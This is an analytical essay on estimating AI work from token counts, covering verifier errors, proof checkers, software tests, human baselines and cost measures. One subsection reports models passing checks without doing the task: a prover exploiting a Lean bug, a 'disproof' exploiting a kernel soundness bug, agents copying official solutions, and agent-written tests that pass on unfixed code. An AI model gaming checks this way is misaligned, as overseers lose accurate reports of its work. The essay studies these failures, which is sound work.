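Dividing total tokens by tokens per completed task is better than dividing them by a human rate of thought. If both numbers come from the same model, at the same settings and on the same work, differences in tokenizers and verbosity cancel out. A new tokenizer that produces 30% more tokens raises both numbers by 30% and leaves the estimated number of tasks unchanged. A company that samples its own agents' work can therefore estimate how many tasks they completed, or how many tokens it will need next month.

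Public totals rarely meet those conditions, because they mix many kinds of task. Bai and colleagues estimate that an agent uses 3,500 times as many tokens on a programming task as a model uses to answer a typical reasoning question in one go. Suppose a service handles only such questions, and then one request in a hundred becomes a programming task. Average tokens per request would rise nearly 36-fold. A forecaster who kept using the old ratio would report nearly 36 times as many completed tasks, although the number of requests had not changed. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports a similar spread in HAL's results, where the cost of a single benchmark run varied by four orders of magnitude.

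The forecaster also needs to know which types of tokens each figure includes. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper*, cached input made up 90 to 94% of an agent's tokens and output made up 2.5 to 3.6%. Dividing a total that includes input by the number of output tokens per completed task would therefore overstate the number of completed tasks by a factor of about 28 to 40.

*Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* recommends that benchmarks for programming agents report the cost per success along with the success rate, the number of each kind of token, the model and effort setting, and how the testers treated retries and failures. McFadyen and colleagues recommend giving success rates over a range of budgets. Readers can use this information to check whether a ratio fits the work in question. Even a ratio that fits gives only a count of completed tasks, in which a one-line answer counts the same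 as a week of programming. Estimating labour therefore also requires the human time each task would take.

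## Tokens per verified result

Most work has no answer key, so when a company asks an agent for a new feature, or a mathematician asks for a proof of an open conjecture, someone or something has to decide whether to accept the result. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example in which a small Llama model attempted school competition problems thousands of times each. At least one attempt was right on 98% of the problems, but the most common answer was right on only about 43%.

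Tokens per verified result is the number of tokens used to produce and check results, divided by the number of results a verifier accepts. The verifier can be a proof checker, a test suite, a person or another model. All of them make mistakes, so an accepted result is not always correct.

### From attempts to accepted results

Let *p* be the chance that an attempt produces a correct result, *s* the chance that the verifier accepts a correct result, and *f* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Suppose *p* is 0.5, *s* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.2. On average, 100 attempts then turn out like this:

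| | Accepted | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct results | 45 | 5 |
| Wrong results | 10 | 40 |

In general, a share *ps* of attempts are correct and accepted, and a share (1 − *p*)*f* are wrong and accepted. If producing a result takes *T* tokens and checking it takes *V*, the retry argument behind *T*/*p* gives

tokens per accepted result = (*T* + *V*)/(*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

tokens per accepted and correct result = (*T* + *V*)/(*ps*)

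With *T* at 100,000 and *V* at 20,000, the 100 attempts use 12 million tokens, or about 218,000 for each of the 55 accepted results and 267,000 for each of the 45 that are also correct. About 82% of the accepted results are correct. A verifier that used no tokens and made no errors would reduce the tokens per correct accepted result to *T*/*p*, or 200,000. Of the extra 67,000 tokens, 40,000 go to checking and the rest to replacing correct results that the verifier rejected.

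A careless verifier makes an agent look more efficient. If *f* rises from 0.2 to 0.6, tokens per accepted result fall from 218,000 to 160,000, although only 60% of the accepted results are now correct. A seller paid per accepted result would gain from lax checks, much like one paid per resolved case. Tokens per accepted and correct result stay at 267,000 because that formula ignores wrong results that are accepted. Neither figure is very informative without the share of accepted results that are correct.

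Retrying doesn't raise that share, because every new attempt faces the same verifier. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that false acceptances therefore limit accuracy, however much computing power an operator uses. The limit is lower on hard tasks because more wrong results reach the verifier. If *p* falls to 0.05 and the verifier stays the same, only 19% of accepted results are correct. Tokens per accepted result rise to 511,000, but tokens per accepted and correct result rise tenfold, to 2.7 million.

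An operator can count accepted results directly. To estimate how many of them are correct, the operator needs a sample of work that someone has checked by a more reliable method, and the sample has to resemble the rest of the work.

### Proof checkers

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A proof in Lean is code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows. The check uses no tokens, so *V* is zero, but writing a proof in this form can greatly increase *T*.

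The kernel checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but not whether that statement is the one somebody wanted proved. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) points out that a system which mistakenly allowed zero could produce a formally certified disproof. For example, 0³ + 1³ = 1³ would then be a counterexample. Lean's conventions can also change what a statement means. In its arithmetic for whole numbers from zero upwards, 2 − 3 equals 0.

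Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five widely used sets of Lean problems, including their copies. They found nearly 400 defects that a program could confirm, such as theorems that were false as written. Other defects made problems easier, for instance by dropping half the question.

The error rate can be much higher when a model also translates the problem into Lean. *From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026) tested Aristotle, Harmonic's theorem prover, on 823 problems from a classic analysis book. Lean accepted proofs for 97.6% of the problems, but only 67.3% of the translations stated the right theorem. At most 69% of the accepted proofs therefore proved the right theorem, so the average number of tokens per correct result was at least 45% higher than per accepted proof.

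A person can catch such errors by comparing the formal statement with the intended claim. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), this is much less work than checking the proof, because the statement is usually far shorter. Models make this comparison less reliably than people do. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to put part of statistical theory into Lean, three wrongly stated theorems passed several rounds of AI review before a human found counterexamples.

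Even when a proof is correct, the written paper and the code can differ. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) describes a preprint that compares OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, with its Lean version. The preprint argues that one estimate in the paper needs four additional derivatives while the Lean result it cites uses five, a difference that a reader who wants to build on the paper would need to know about.

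With a carefully checked statement, *f* is close to zero, and the two formulas give nearly the same answer. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 open conjectures, nearly all from problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who runs a website about these problems, reviewed the statements, which a model had translated. GPT-6 Astra proved or disproved two conjectures within a budget of $300 per conjecture, at an expected cost of roughly $10,000 per resolution. The other models resolved none. Further attempts, some with larger budgets, brought Astra's total to five, at a cost of over $220,000 in all, or about $44,000 each.

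Proof checkers can still miss correct work. A model may find a valid argument but fail to write it in Lean, perhaps because Lean's library lacks a standard result the argument depends on. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that their scores may substantially understate mathematical ability for this reason.

### Software tests

Tests also take few resources to run, but they cover only the behaviour somebody thought to test. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared tests with the judgement of maintainers, who decide which changes go into an open-source project. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

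The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used this figure as a baseline so that the models would not lose points for the maintainers' inconsistency. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. An agent that uses 400,000 tokens for each patch that passes the tests would therefore use about 800,000 for each patch that a maintainer would merge.

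Some of the rejected patches did not fix the bug or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, and a user who only wanted the bug fixed might have counted them as correct. So *f* depends partly on what the result is for. METR also notes that the agents did not get a chance to respond to feedback, as human developers usually do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

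Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of programming problems, are broken. Some tests required details missing from the instructions, which lowers *s*. Others covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass, which raises *f*. Human engineers called low coverage the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, and OpenAI's AI-assisted review did so in 4.1%.

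The same tests can have different error rates for different models. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, using a more thorough set of tests to identify wrong solutions. The ordinary tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o, presumably because the stronger model's mistakes were subtler. An operator who switches models therefore has to measure *f* again.

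Code may also need fixes after a maintainer accepts it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent-written pull requests and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human-written ones. The agent that wrote the original code also wrote about 70% of the fixes. The tokens used for those fixes should count toward the original result, but a count that stops at the merge omits them.

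### Expert graders

Experts can judge work that no program can check, though they often disagree. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. Thirty experts graded the 39 resulting proofs, with two or three grading each proof. Seven of the ten problems received at least one proof that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reused these grades but excluded one system's proofs and those on which the experts disagreed, which left 16 of the 39. The excluded system had produced at most ten proofs, so the experts had disagreed on nearly half of the rest.

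Experts' own solutions can be wrong too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collects 50 unpublished calculations from current research in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. When consulted, the experts who had supplied those problems found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers turned out to be right.

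The table shows the results with corrected solutions and web access. The total tokens include cached input, and the costs use list prices.

| Model | Correct, of 50 | Total tokens per correct answer | Output tokens per correct answer | Cost per correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 0.76 million | 19,000 | $2.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 4.6 million | 155,000 | $5.23 |
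| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 17.8 million | 169,000 | $2.79 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 38.0 million | 853,000 | $1.39 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 46.3 million | 461,000 | $14.84 |

DeepSeek's model used 50 times as many tokens per correct answer as Astra, but cost the least per correct answer. Each model attempted each problem only once, and the models did not all use the same harness, so small differences between their results mean little.

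If five of Astra's correct answers had stayed marked wrong, its tokens per correct answer would have been 11% higher. Mistakes in an answer key like this one mostly cause correct answers to be marked wrong, since a wrong answer would be accepted only if the agent made the same mistake as the expert. They therefore lower the scores of the best models most, because those models would otherwise have got the problems right.

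### Models as judges

A model can check work of any kind, but its checks use tokens, so *V* is no longer zero. Iyengar examined how eight models from 2025 or earlier judged answers to MATH-500 problems. On average, they accepted 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones. If half of the answers were correct, about 65% of the accepted answers would be correct.

Asking more judges may not help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Iyengar also simulated asking a randomly chosen judge nine times and taking the majority verdict, which accepted 96% of the correct answers and 53% of the wrong ones. If each check takes 20,000 tokens and producing an answer takes 100,000, using nine checks instead of one would raise the tokens per correct accepted answer from 258,000 to 586,000. It would also slightly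 lower the share of accepted answers that are correct.

On GPQA's science questions, with 64 candidate answers to choose from, nine checks did raise the share of questions answered correctly, by 4.8 percentage points. A forecast based on the judges' average error rates had predicted a gain of 10 points. The forecast was too high because the judges' error rates varied with question difficulty, so a single *s* and *f* for a mixed set of tasks can mislead.

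Judges can also mistake an unfamiliar approach for an error. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), experts reviewed every error a model judge reported in a set of AI-written proofs, and they confirmed 26 and overturned three. In those three, the judge had objected to a missing case that a longer human proof covered but the theorem didn't require.

### Passing the check without doing the task

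When a checker supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, training can reinforce a trick that gets past the checker as readily as it reinforces a real solution. In older versions of Lean, a bug let one command report success even though the kernel had not checked the proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe at least three proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, that relied on this bug.

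A faulty problem can also let a model succeed without doing the intended mathematics. One early Lean version of a competition problem had contradictory assumptions. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a prover could finish the proof just by deriving the contradiction.

Adamczewski and Bloom used a stricter program called Comparator, which accepts a proof only if it establishes exactly the given statement. It blocks tricks such as redefining a term or adding the conclusion as an assumption. But the kernel itself can have bugs. Lean's release notes (2026) describe one, fixed in July 2026, that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted, even with Comparator. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian quotes an account in which an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, exploited this bug. A second, independently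 written checker did not have this bug, so running it alongside the kernel makes an error less likely.

In software tasks, an agent can copy an existing solution, much as some agents in HAL's tests looked up official answers. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent attempted tasks that developers of two open-source projects had already completed. METR excluded several runs in which the agent found the original solution online.

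Tests that an agent writes may also provide little evidence. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes in which agents had tried to make programs faster. Only 18 made the program faster, and nine made no significant difference or slowed it down. Of the 28 changes that came with usable tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the old code, so passing them was no evidence that the problem was fixed. Accepting wrong results lowers the number of tokens per accepted result, whether or not the agent cheated deliberately.

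### Work that is hard to check

Tokens per verified result can favour work that is easy to check. Good tests can show whether a bug fix works, but a strategy paper or a new research question has to be judged by opinion or left out of the count. Chandra and colleagues note that a physicist reaches a calculation with a checkable answer only late in the research, after someone has developed a theory, decided what to ask about it and turned that question into a calculation.

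Formal proof extends automatic checking to more of mathematics. Most open problems require a proof of a general statement, and few require an object that a program can test directly, such as a graph with a certain property. Lean can check a proof of any general statement that its library has the definitions to express. But it can't measure whether a conjecture is interesting, and Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposal for doing so.

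This bias matters most when a forecaster extrapolates from programming to other office work. METR suggests that models may be better at tasks that programs can score, because developers use such scores in training. If so, tokens per verified result on programming tasks would underestimate the tokens needed for other office work. The bias matters less when a company compares two agents on the same kind of task with the same verifier, since it affects both.

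### Useful results that fail the check

A yes-or-no verdict also leaves out the value of partial results. In METR's 2025 study, an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches and found none ready to merge, so the tokens per accepted result were infinite. But the reviewers estimated that the patches that passed the tests needed an average of 26 minutes of repair. The original developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task, so a patch that was unacceptable as it stood might still have saved most of an hour. The repair estimate is rough and covers only four patches.

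Mathematicians value partial results too. For two more problems in the First Proof test, at least one proof needed major revisions, meaning its approach might work after a lot of human effort. FrontierMath Erdős gives no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply a famous unsolved problem, although mathematicians often consider such a result a final answer to the conjecture.

One remedy is to accept results that are nearly finished. METR tried this in its 2026 study by counting patches that maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to mergeable. The models' scores were still about half of what the tests implied, so strict standards for finishing touches don't explain most of the gap. With a lower threshold, someone also still has to finish the work, and the token count doesn't include that person's time.

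### Checking by people

When a person checks the work, *V* is zero tokens however long the check takes. In the worked example, replacing the model that checks results with an equally accurate human reviewer would lower tokens per accepted and correct result from 267,000 to 222,000. The process would look more efficient because token counts leave out the reviewer's work. When AI takes over reviewing, as it largely did at the software company that He and colleagues studied, tokens per accepted result can rise while people do less work.

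Grading proofs can take considerable human time. The First Proof experts met at Harvard for two days to grade the 39 proofs. If all 30 attended throughout, that is about a day and a half of expert time per proof, including the proofs they rejected. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a later round of the project included the burden of reading incorrect proofs in its scoring. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes a scale from −1 to 1, with zero for a problem that a system declines to answer. One system declined five of the ten problems and got three right.

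The checking time per accepted and correct result is the time for one check divided by *ps*, the same calculation as for tokens. If a review takes 30 minutes, each correct result takes 67 minutes of human time in the worked example. On the harder tasks, where the agent succeeds 5% of the time, it takes about 11 hours. For many tasks, that would be longer than doing the work by hand.

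## Converting completed tasks into human hours

A count of completed tasks becomes an estimate of labour once each task has a human baseline time, the time a stated kind of person needs to complete it. Task-based conversion credits a model with that time for every task it completes correctly, and with nothing for a failed attempt:

human hours per token = *Hp*/*T*

where *H* is the human baseline time in hours, *p* the success rate and *T* the average number of tokens per attempt.

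Suppose a fleet of chips generates a trillion tokens a day and uses them all on tasks that take a person eight hours. A concise model uses 200,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, while a wordy one uses 2 million and succeeds 90% of the time. Since each task is one person's working day, the number of tasks the fleet completes per day equals the number of people needed to do the same work.

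| | Concise model | Wordy model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts a day | 5 million | 500,000 |
| Tasks completed a day | 4 million | 450,000 |
| Workers, task-based conversion | 4 million | 450,000 |
| Workers, text-rate conversion | 20.8 million | 20.8 million |

At Aschenbrenner's rate of 100 tokens a minute, text-rate conversion gives five times as many workers as task-based conversion for the concise model and 46 times as many for the wordy one. Text-rate conversion would be right only for a model that needed 48,000 tokens per completed eight-hour task, including the tokens used in failed attempts.

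Real workloads mix short and long tasks, so averaging *H* and *p* separately can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose a model completes nine one-hour tasks and fails a 31-hour one. The average task takes a person four hours and the success rate is 90%. Multiplying these gives 3.6 hours of work per attempt, but the model completed only nine hours of work in ten attempts, or 0.9 hours each. Models tend to fail more often on longer tasks, so a forecaster should add up the hours of the tasks a model completed and divide by all the tokens it used.

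### Seven million digital workers

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* applied both kinds of conversion to OpenAI in 2025. It first estimated the company's daily token output in two ways. One estimate divided the number of operations OpenAI's chips could perform in a day, about 10²⁵, by the number GPT-5 probably needs per token. The other started from about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day. Combining the two gave a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day.

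Epoch AI's text-rate conversion used 380 words a minute, as Steinhardt had. At that rate, a person's thinking in an eight-hour day comes to about 240,000 tokens, so 19 trillion tokens equal about 80 million workers. Its task-based conversion used METR's software tasks. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for a full working day. By this method, 19 trillion tokens equal 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

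Epoch AI combined the two approaches into a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, and described the calculation as speculative. The task-based approach, as described, leaves out the success rate. If GPT-5 completed 70% of the one-hour tasks it attempted, the task-based range would fall to between 1.7 million and 17 million.

The estimate covers only tasks that the models of the time could do, so it does not mean that OpenAI could have replaced 7 million employees. This restriction matters even within one field. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes GPT-5's results on software tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company could therefore run any number of copies of GPT-5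 and still not complete the tasks that the model always failed.

### How METR times people

METR uses human completion times to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human time, that the model is expected to complete in half of its attempts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) reports that METR collected more than 800 timed human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. For all but the shortest tasks, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They had about five years' experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR paid them bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others.

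The baseline for most tasks is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If two people took one hour and four hours, the baseline is two hours. METR discarded failed attempts, and on the longer sets of tasks only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Some people gave up because the payment scheme made it worthwhile to move on to another task, and counting their time would have been misleading. But others probably failed because the task was hard, and leaving them out makes the baseline too short.

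Familiarity with the project makes a larger difference. When METR had contractors fix problems in one of its own software projects, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The comparison covered only four small jobs, and the gap might be narrower on long ones, where a newcomer has time to learn the code. If the same gap held for the eight-hour tasks in the example above, the concise model would do the work of 4 million newcomers, or of about 220,000 to 800,000 people who already knew the project. METR recommends treating its times as those of a new hire or freelance contractor.

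People with similar backgrounds also differ in how long they take. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error the size of the spread between people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The same error in the human baseline time would put the concise model's workforce between 1.7 million and 9.2 million. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The growth rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, presumably because an error that affects all models equally cancels out in a trend.

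Most human times for long tasks are estimates. METR's enlarged set of January 2026 had 228 tasks, and 31 of them were supposed to take a person at least eight hours, but METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of those. Estimates can be far off even on short tasks. Kwa and colleagues timed contractors on four bug fixes that annotators had put at under 15 minutes, and the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), includes much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

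Human time is also an uneven guide to how difficult a task is for a model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 models to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises steadily below and above that range. This may be partly because people spend much of a short task on things that have little to do with its difficulty. In recordings of tasks that took 5 to 15 minutes, Kwa and colleagues found that people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

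This doesn't invalidate task-based conversion, since an hour of human work counts as an hour however hard the task is for a model. But it does mean that forecasters can't assume a success rate measured on 30-minute tasks will fall smoothly as tasks get longer. A model that solves 1,000 separate one-hour problems has done 1,000 hours of work, but that isn't evidence that it could complete a 1,000-hour project. METR would still call each problem a one-hour task, because 1,000 people could have solved them in parallel.

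### Human times for office work

GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, covers a much wider range of jobs (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations, including law, nursing, accounting and film editing. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on work they had done and reported how long each had taken. Other members of the same occupation checked the figures and corrected errors. Nobody timed the work, so the figures depend on memory and judgement, but they come from experienced people doing their own jobs, whereas METR's come mostly from newcomers.

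| GDPval tasks | Shortest | Median | Mean | Longest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public set of 220 | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 9.5 hours | 100 hours |
| Full set of 1,320 | 15 minutes | 4 hours | 8.6 hours | 605 hours |

These are differences between tasks, so they don't show how far two experts would differ on the same one. The average is also uncertain. In their analysis of speed and cost, Patwardhan and colleagues use an average of 404 minutes (6.7 hours) for the same 220 tasks. A forecaster who used 9.5 hours instead would estimate that the same completions equal the work of 41% more workers.

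The analysis of speed and cost also shows how much of the credited time a customer actually saves. GPT-5 produced its work 90 times as fast as the experts, or in about four and a half minutes. A person then needed an average of 109 minutes to review it, and graders preferred the model's version to the expert's only 39% of the time. If the customer keeps asking until a version is good enough, each accepted result takes

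(4.5 + 109)/0.39 ≈ 291 minutes

and nearly all of that is a person's time. The saving is 113 minutes, or 28% of the 404 that task-based conversion would credit to the model. GPT-4o, an older model with a success rate of 12.5%, comes out worse. With reviews included, it would take customers more than twice as long to get a result from it as to do the work themselves. Task-based conversion would still credit it with 50 minutes of human work per attempt.

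These estimates of savings are probably too low. Patwardhan and colleagues note that people get quicker at reviewing and can improve the request after a failure. The standard was also strict, since graders most often described GPT-5's losing entries as acceptable but worse than the expert's. Newer models also succeed more often, so people do fewer reviews per accepted result. But any estimate of the labour AI saves still has to subtract the hours people spend checking.

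### Easy for a model, slow for a person

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that some tasks would take people a very long time but AI very little. Translation is an example. Suppose a professional needs four days to translate a 10,000-word report, and a model does it equally well in 13,300 tokens without reasoning. A trillion tokens a day would then produce 75 million reports, the work of 300 million translators. This time task-based conversion gives a higher figure than text-rate conversion, which still gives 20.8 million workers.

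The arithmetic is correct, but the figure of 300 million assumes that people translate by hand. A translator who starts from a machine's draft might finish the report in a day, which would lower the figure to 75 million. Similarly, a spreadsheet can do in a second what would take a clerk with a pencil several weeks, but nobody converts its output into a number of clerks, because clerks now use spreadsheets too. A human baseline time should therefore come with a list of the tools the person had. On most of its tasks, METR excluded attempts in which people had used forbidden AI tools, but it allowed such tools on its seven machine-learning research tasks.

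*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which measures the energy that AI systems use on GDPval's 220 public tasks, has two baselines: the time an expert took alone, and the time an expert took with AI, including writing the request, waiting for the model, and reviewing and correcting its work. The study relies mainly on the first, which is better for comparing AI systems over several years because it doesn't depend on any particular model. The second is better for estimating how many of today's workers a model could replace, because many of them already use AI.

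A figure like 300 million translators also doesn't apply to other kinds of work. The same tokens might do the work of 450,000 programmers, but one figure can't be converted into the other, because a company can't use spare translation capacity to fix bugs. A forecast should therefore report a separate figure for each kind of task.

### Work nobody would have paid for

When a task becomes nearly free, people ask for far more of it. Suppose a company has an agent summarise 1,000 recorded meetings, each of which would take an employee an hour. Without the agent, the company would have paid for summaries of only the 50 most important meetings. Task-based conversion counts this as 1,000 hours of work, but the agent replaced only 50 hours of paid labour. The other 950 summaries were evidently worth less to the company than an hour's wage each, so multiplying all 1,000 hours by the wage would also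 overstate the value of the work.

It is unclear how much AI use is of this kind. Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, found that 16.8% of work-related ChatGPT messages in OpenAI's sample concerned tasks historically associated with another occupation. A shop manager who asks for help with a contract might otherwise have hired a lawyer, or might have signed it without advice. Some AI use clearly replaces paid work. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises a survey of 1,106 employed Americans, in which one in five had used AI for tasks they once handed to a colleague or contractor. Neither figure measures hours of work.

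A forecaster interested in jobs therefore needs to know what people would have paid for without AI, which can't be determined from tokens or completed tasks. The 1,000 hours are the right figure for a forecaster interested in how much AI could do.

### A proof with no human baseline

Task-based conversion fails when no person has completed the task. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time, even if the fluid starts at rest and the force acting on it is smooth. Mathematicians had tried to settle the question for about 90 years. Credit is in dispute because two mathematicians had unpublished results on closely related equations. The resources used for the proof are unusually well documented.

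According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. They found it 88 hours after the first agents started, having generated about 130 billion output tokens. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. Here are some ways to turn this into human time, taking 2,000 hours as a working year:

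| Method | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text-rate conversion | 130 billion tokens ÷ 6,000 an hour | 10,800 working years |
| Counting each agent as a person | 10,000 agents × 88 hours | 440 working years |
| Task-based conversion | Human baseline time unknown | No answer |

The first two results differ by a factor of 25, and neither measures how long people would have needed. The first depends on how many tokens the agents happened to use, and the second treats an agent as a person simply because it is a separate process. (The second is also an upper limit, since OpenAI moved agents onto the problem during the effort.)

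The 90 years that mathematicians spent on the problem cannot serve as a baseline either. Most worked on it only occasionally, none had solved it, and the agents could read their partial results in a stored copy of the internet. *H* might be 50 years for a team of ten, or no team might ever have succeeded.

*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes predicting human completion times from model performance, without a new human study for every benchmark. This could fill gaps among tasks similar to those people have already done. It is unlikely to help with Navier–Stokes, because the prediction would have to extend from tasks that take hours or days to one that nobody had finished. It would also be circular to estimate the human time from a model's performance and then use that time to measure the model's work.

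The other terms in the formula are uncertain too. Nobody knows the success rate, since OpenAI reported one effort and it succeeded. The company started on all the open Millennium Prize problems, a famous list of very hard math questions, and moved agents to Navier–Stokes after a smaller group solved a related problem. The agents used about 300 billion output tokens across everything they tried, so the proof took either 130 billion or 300 billion, depending on whether the work on other problems counts as failed attempts. OpenAI's researchers also chose which problem to concentrate on and passed useful ideas between groups of agents, and no token count includes their time.

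For a result like this, or for the open Erdős conjectures that GPT-6 Astra resolved, it is better to report the result and the resources separately and leave out the human hours. A forecaster who needs a single total for all AI work will have to exclude such results, even though they may be among the most valuable things AI has done.

### Whether the tokens are needed

Multiplying a token total by *Hp*/*T* estimates the number of completed tasks and then credits the human time for each. An operator who already knows how many tasks its agents completed can skip the first step:

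human hours = completed tasks × *H*

The number of tokens doesn't affect this estimate. If a company's agents completed 10,000 tasks last month that would each take a person two hours, they did 20,000 human hours of work, whether they used a billion tokens or a hundred billion.

A forecaster still needs some measure of resources to estimate how many tasks a given budget or supply of chips could complete. Tokens are one option, but dollars, computation and elapsed time are often better, and the choice can reverse a comparison. Suppose the concise model from the start of this section has 200 billion active parameters, costs $50 per million tokens and generates 50 tokens a second. The wordy one has 10 billion active parameters, costs $2 and generates 200 tokens a second. Counting only generated tokens and leaving out attention, they compare as follows on eight-hour tasks:

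| | Concise model | Wordy model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens per human hour of completed work | 31,000 | 278,000 |
| Dollars per human hour | $1.56 | $0.56 |
| Operations per human hour | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 5.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| Elapsed time per attempt | 67 minutes | 167 minutes |

The wordy model uses nine times as many tokens per hour of work but costs about a third as much and uses less than half the computation. A buyer would probably choose it unless the work was urgent.

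**Dollars** suit a company deciding between a model and an employee, because wages are in dollars too. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 could do an hour's debugging for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for an engineer. Kwa and colleagues found that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a Google engineer would have earned in the same time. That comparison leaves out the cost of failed runs, which the cost-of-pass calculation includes.

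But such figures go out of date quickly. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year for leading models. Epoch AI put the fall at about 47% a quarter, or thirteenfold a year. At that rate, an hour of work that cost $10 in January would cost less than $1 the following January. Prices may also differ from what a provider spends. Willison calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, but pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run. In Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI executives said only that solving Navier–Stokes cost "millions of dollars".

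**Computation** suits long-range forecasts because chip production limits how much of it there will be. It also allows a direct comparison with the brain. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day in 2025 equalled only about 100,000 people, a seventieth of Epoch AI's main estimate. This comparison is not very useful, because the figure for the brain is very uncertain and because, like the older forecasts based on operations per second, it measures capacity instead of work.

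Running agents takes fast memory and fast connections between chips as well as arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. A forecaster who used the arithmetic figure and assumed that both grew at the same rate would have underestimated how many tasks the chips could complete. Another Epoch AI estimate, based on chip memory, is that the chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once using leading models. Converting those agents into an equivalent number of human workers would still require knowing how many tasks each agent completes in a day. Another option is to measure energy directly, as *Joules-to-GDP* does, including the energy used on runs that fail or time out.

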